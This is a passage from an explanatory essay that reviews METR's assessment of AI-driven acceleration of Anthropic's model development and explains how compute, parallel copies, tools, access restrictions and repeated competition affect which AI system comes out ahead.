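The best outside evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* presents its main conclusions at length. METR's staff reviewed internal data and interviewed employees over 11 weeks. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times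 as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR thinks AI may account for 80% of it, though it calls the figure uncertain. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. At twice the old rate, a one-month lead represents as much progress as two months did before.

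The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that reasonable changes to the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

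Even a true doubling would not show that the process can sustain itself, because each improvement would also have to speed up the next by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding it. METR heard that AI helps mostly as an assistant to human researchers. CNA reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, Dario Amodei said in late November that current models cannot create their successors without people, though he thinks they may soon be able to.

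METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. thezvi argues that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The extrapolation assumes that AI will go from assisting researchers to replacing them, and METR saw only early signs of that shift.

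The report also provides little evidence about two copies trained a month apart. It compares periods in which Anthropic's staff had very different amounts of help from AI, so the difference between two neighbouring checkpoints is probably much smaller. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the newest internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, roughly double their estimate with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But Infobae reports that METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

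Any growing lead would also belong to the developer, because a finished model does not get better by helping to design its successor. If one company owns both copies, its researchers can use the stronger one to improve either project, though Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model this way would delay the benefit. The lead would grow most between two companies that each rely on their own models.

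### How the weaker system can come out ahead

A less-trained system can outperform a longer-trained one if its owner spends more computation on each answer or runs more copies of it. If one copy has a 27% chance of completing a task, three independent copies have a 61% chance that at least one will succeed, which is higher than the chance for a single copy of a system that succeeds 52% of the time. Running more copies helps only if failed attempts do no harm and someone can recognise the success. Copies that share a weakness will also tend to fail together, which would make the chance lower than 61%.

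Searching for software flaws suits this approach because many copies can examine different pieces of code at once. Epoch AI cites a claim by the security company AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large program, so the claim does not show that the small models could have done the same work. But Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, after curl's maintainers had reportedly run several other AI scanners on it.

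Better tools can also make up for less training. A coding model that can run tests can discard its wrong answers, which gives it an advantage over a stronger model that has to get the program right without testing it. Search similarly helped AlphaGo Zero's network, raising its rating by more than 2,000 points.

A further round of post-training can also reverse which of two models is more capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar pretraining losses but very different abilities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a one-off jump in performance when reasoning models appeared, followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration. Developers increased both reinforcement learning and the computation models use when answering in the same few months, so the data cannot show how much each change contributed.

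More training can make a model worse if it is the wrong kind. In *There Is No Free Loop*, researchers continued pretraining a small model on a mixture of web text and mathematics, then briefly fine-tuned it on reasoning. The best version with the additional pretraining scored 46.4%, while a copy that went straight to fine-tuning scored 54.7%.

### Ability is not the same as power

A system's power is how much it can change in the world. This depends partly on its ability, which is what it can do when someone gives it a task and the means to attempt it. It also depends on the system's computing budget and money, what other systems it can reach, and how well people can resist it.

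Running a model with more computing power can matter more than training it for longer. thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than the public does. That is a loose guess, but even 100 times as many attempts would raise a 1% chance of success to 63%, if the attempts were independent and easy to check. Two organisations with identical models could therefore achieve very different things if one had much more compute.

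A system that nobody may use has little power, however capable it is, so restricted access can put a stronger system at a disadvantage. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released when METR published its report. The public could use weaker models but not those three. UNN adds that Anthropic postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones.

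The advantage also depends on how many times the systems compete. If the longer-trained system wins 52% of games on average, it has almost no advantage in one decisive game, but about a 90% chance of winning more than half of 1,001 games. A small lead could therefore be worth a lot in activities repeated thousands of times with similar stakes, such as trading. In a single confrontation, a system with slightly less training could easily win, especially if its owner had more computers or had prepared better defences.
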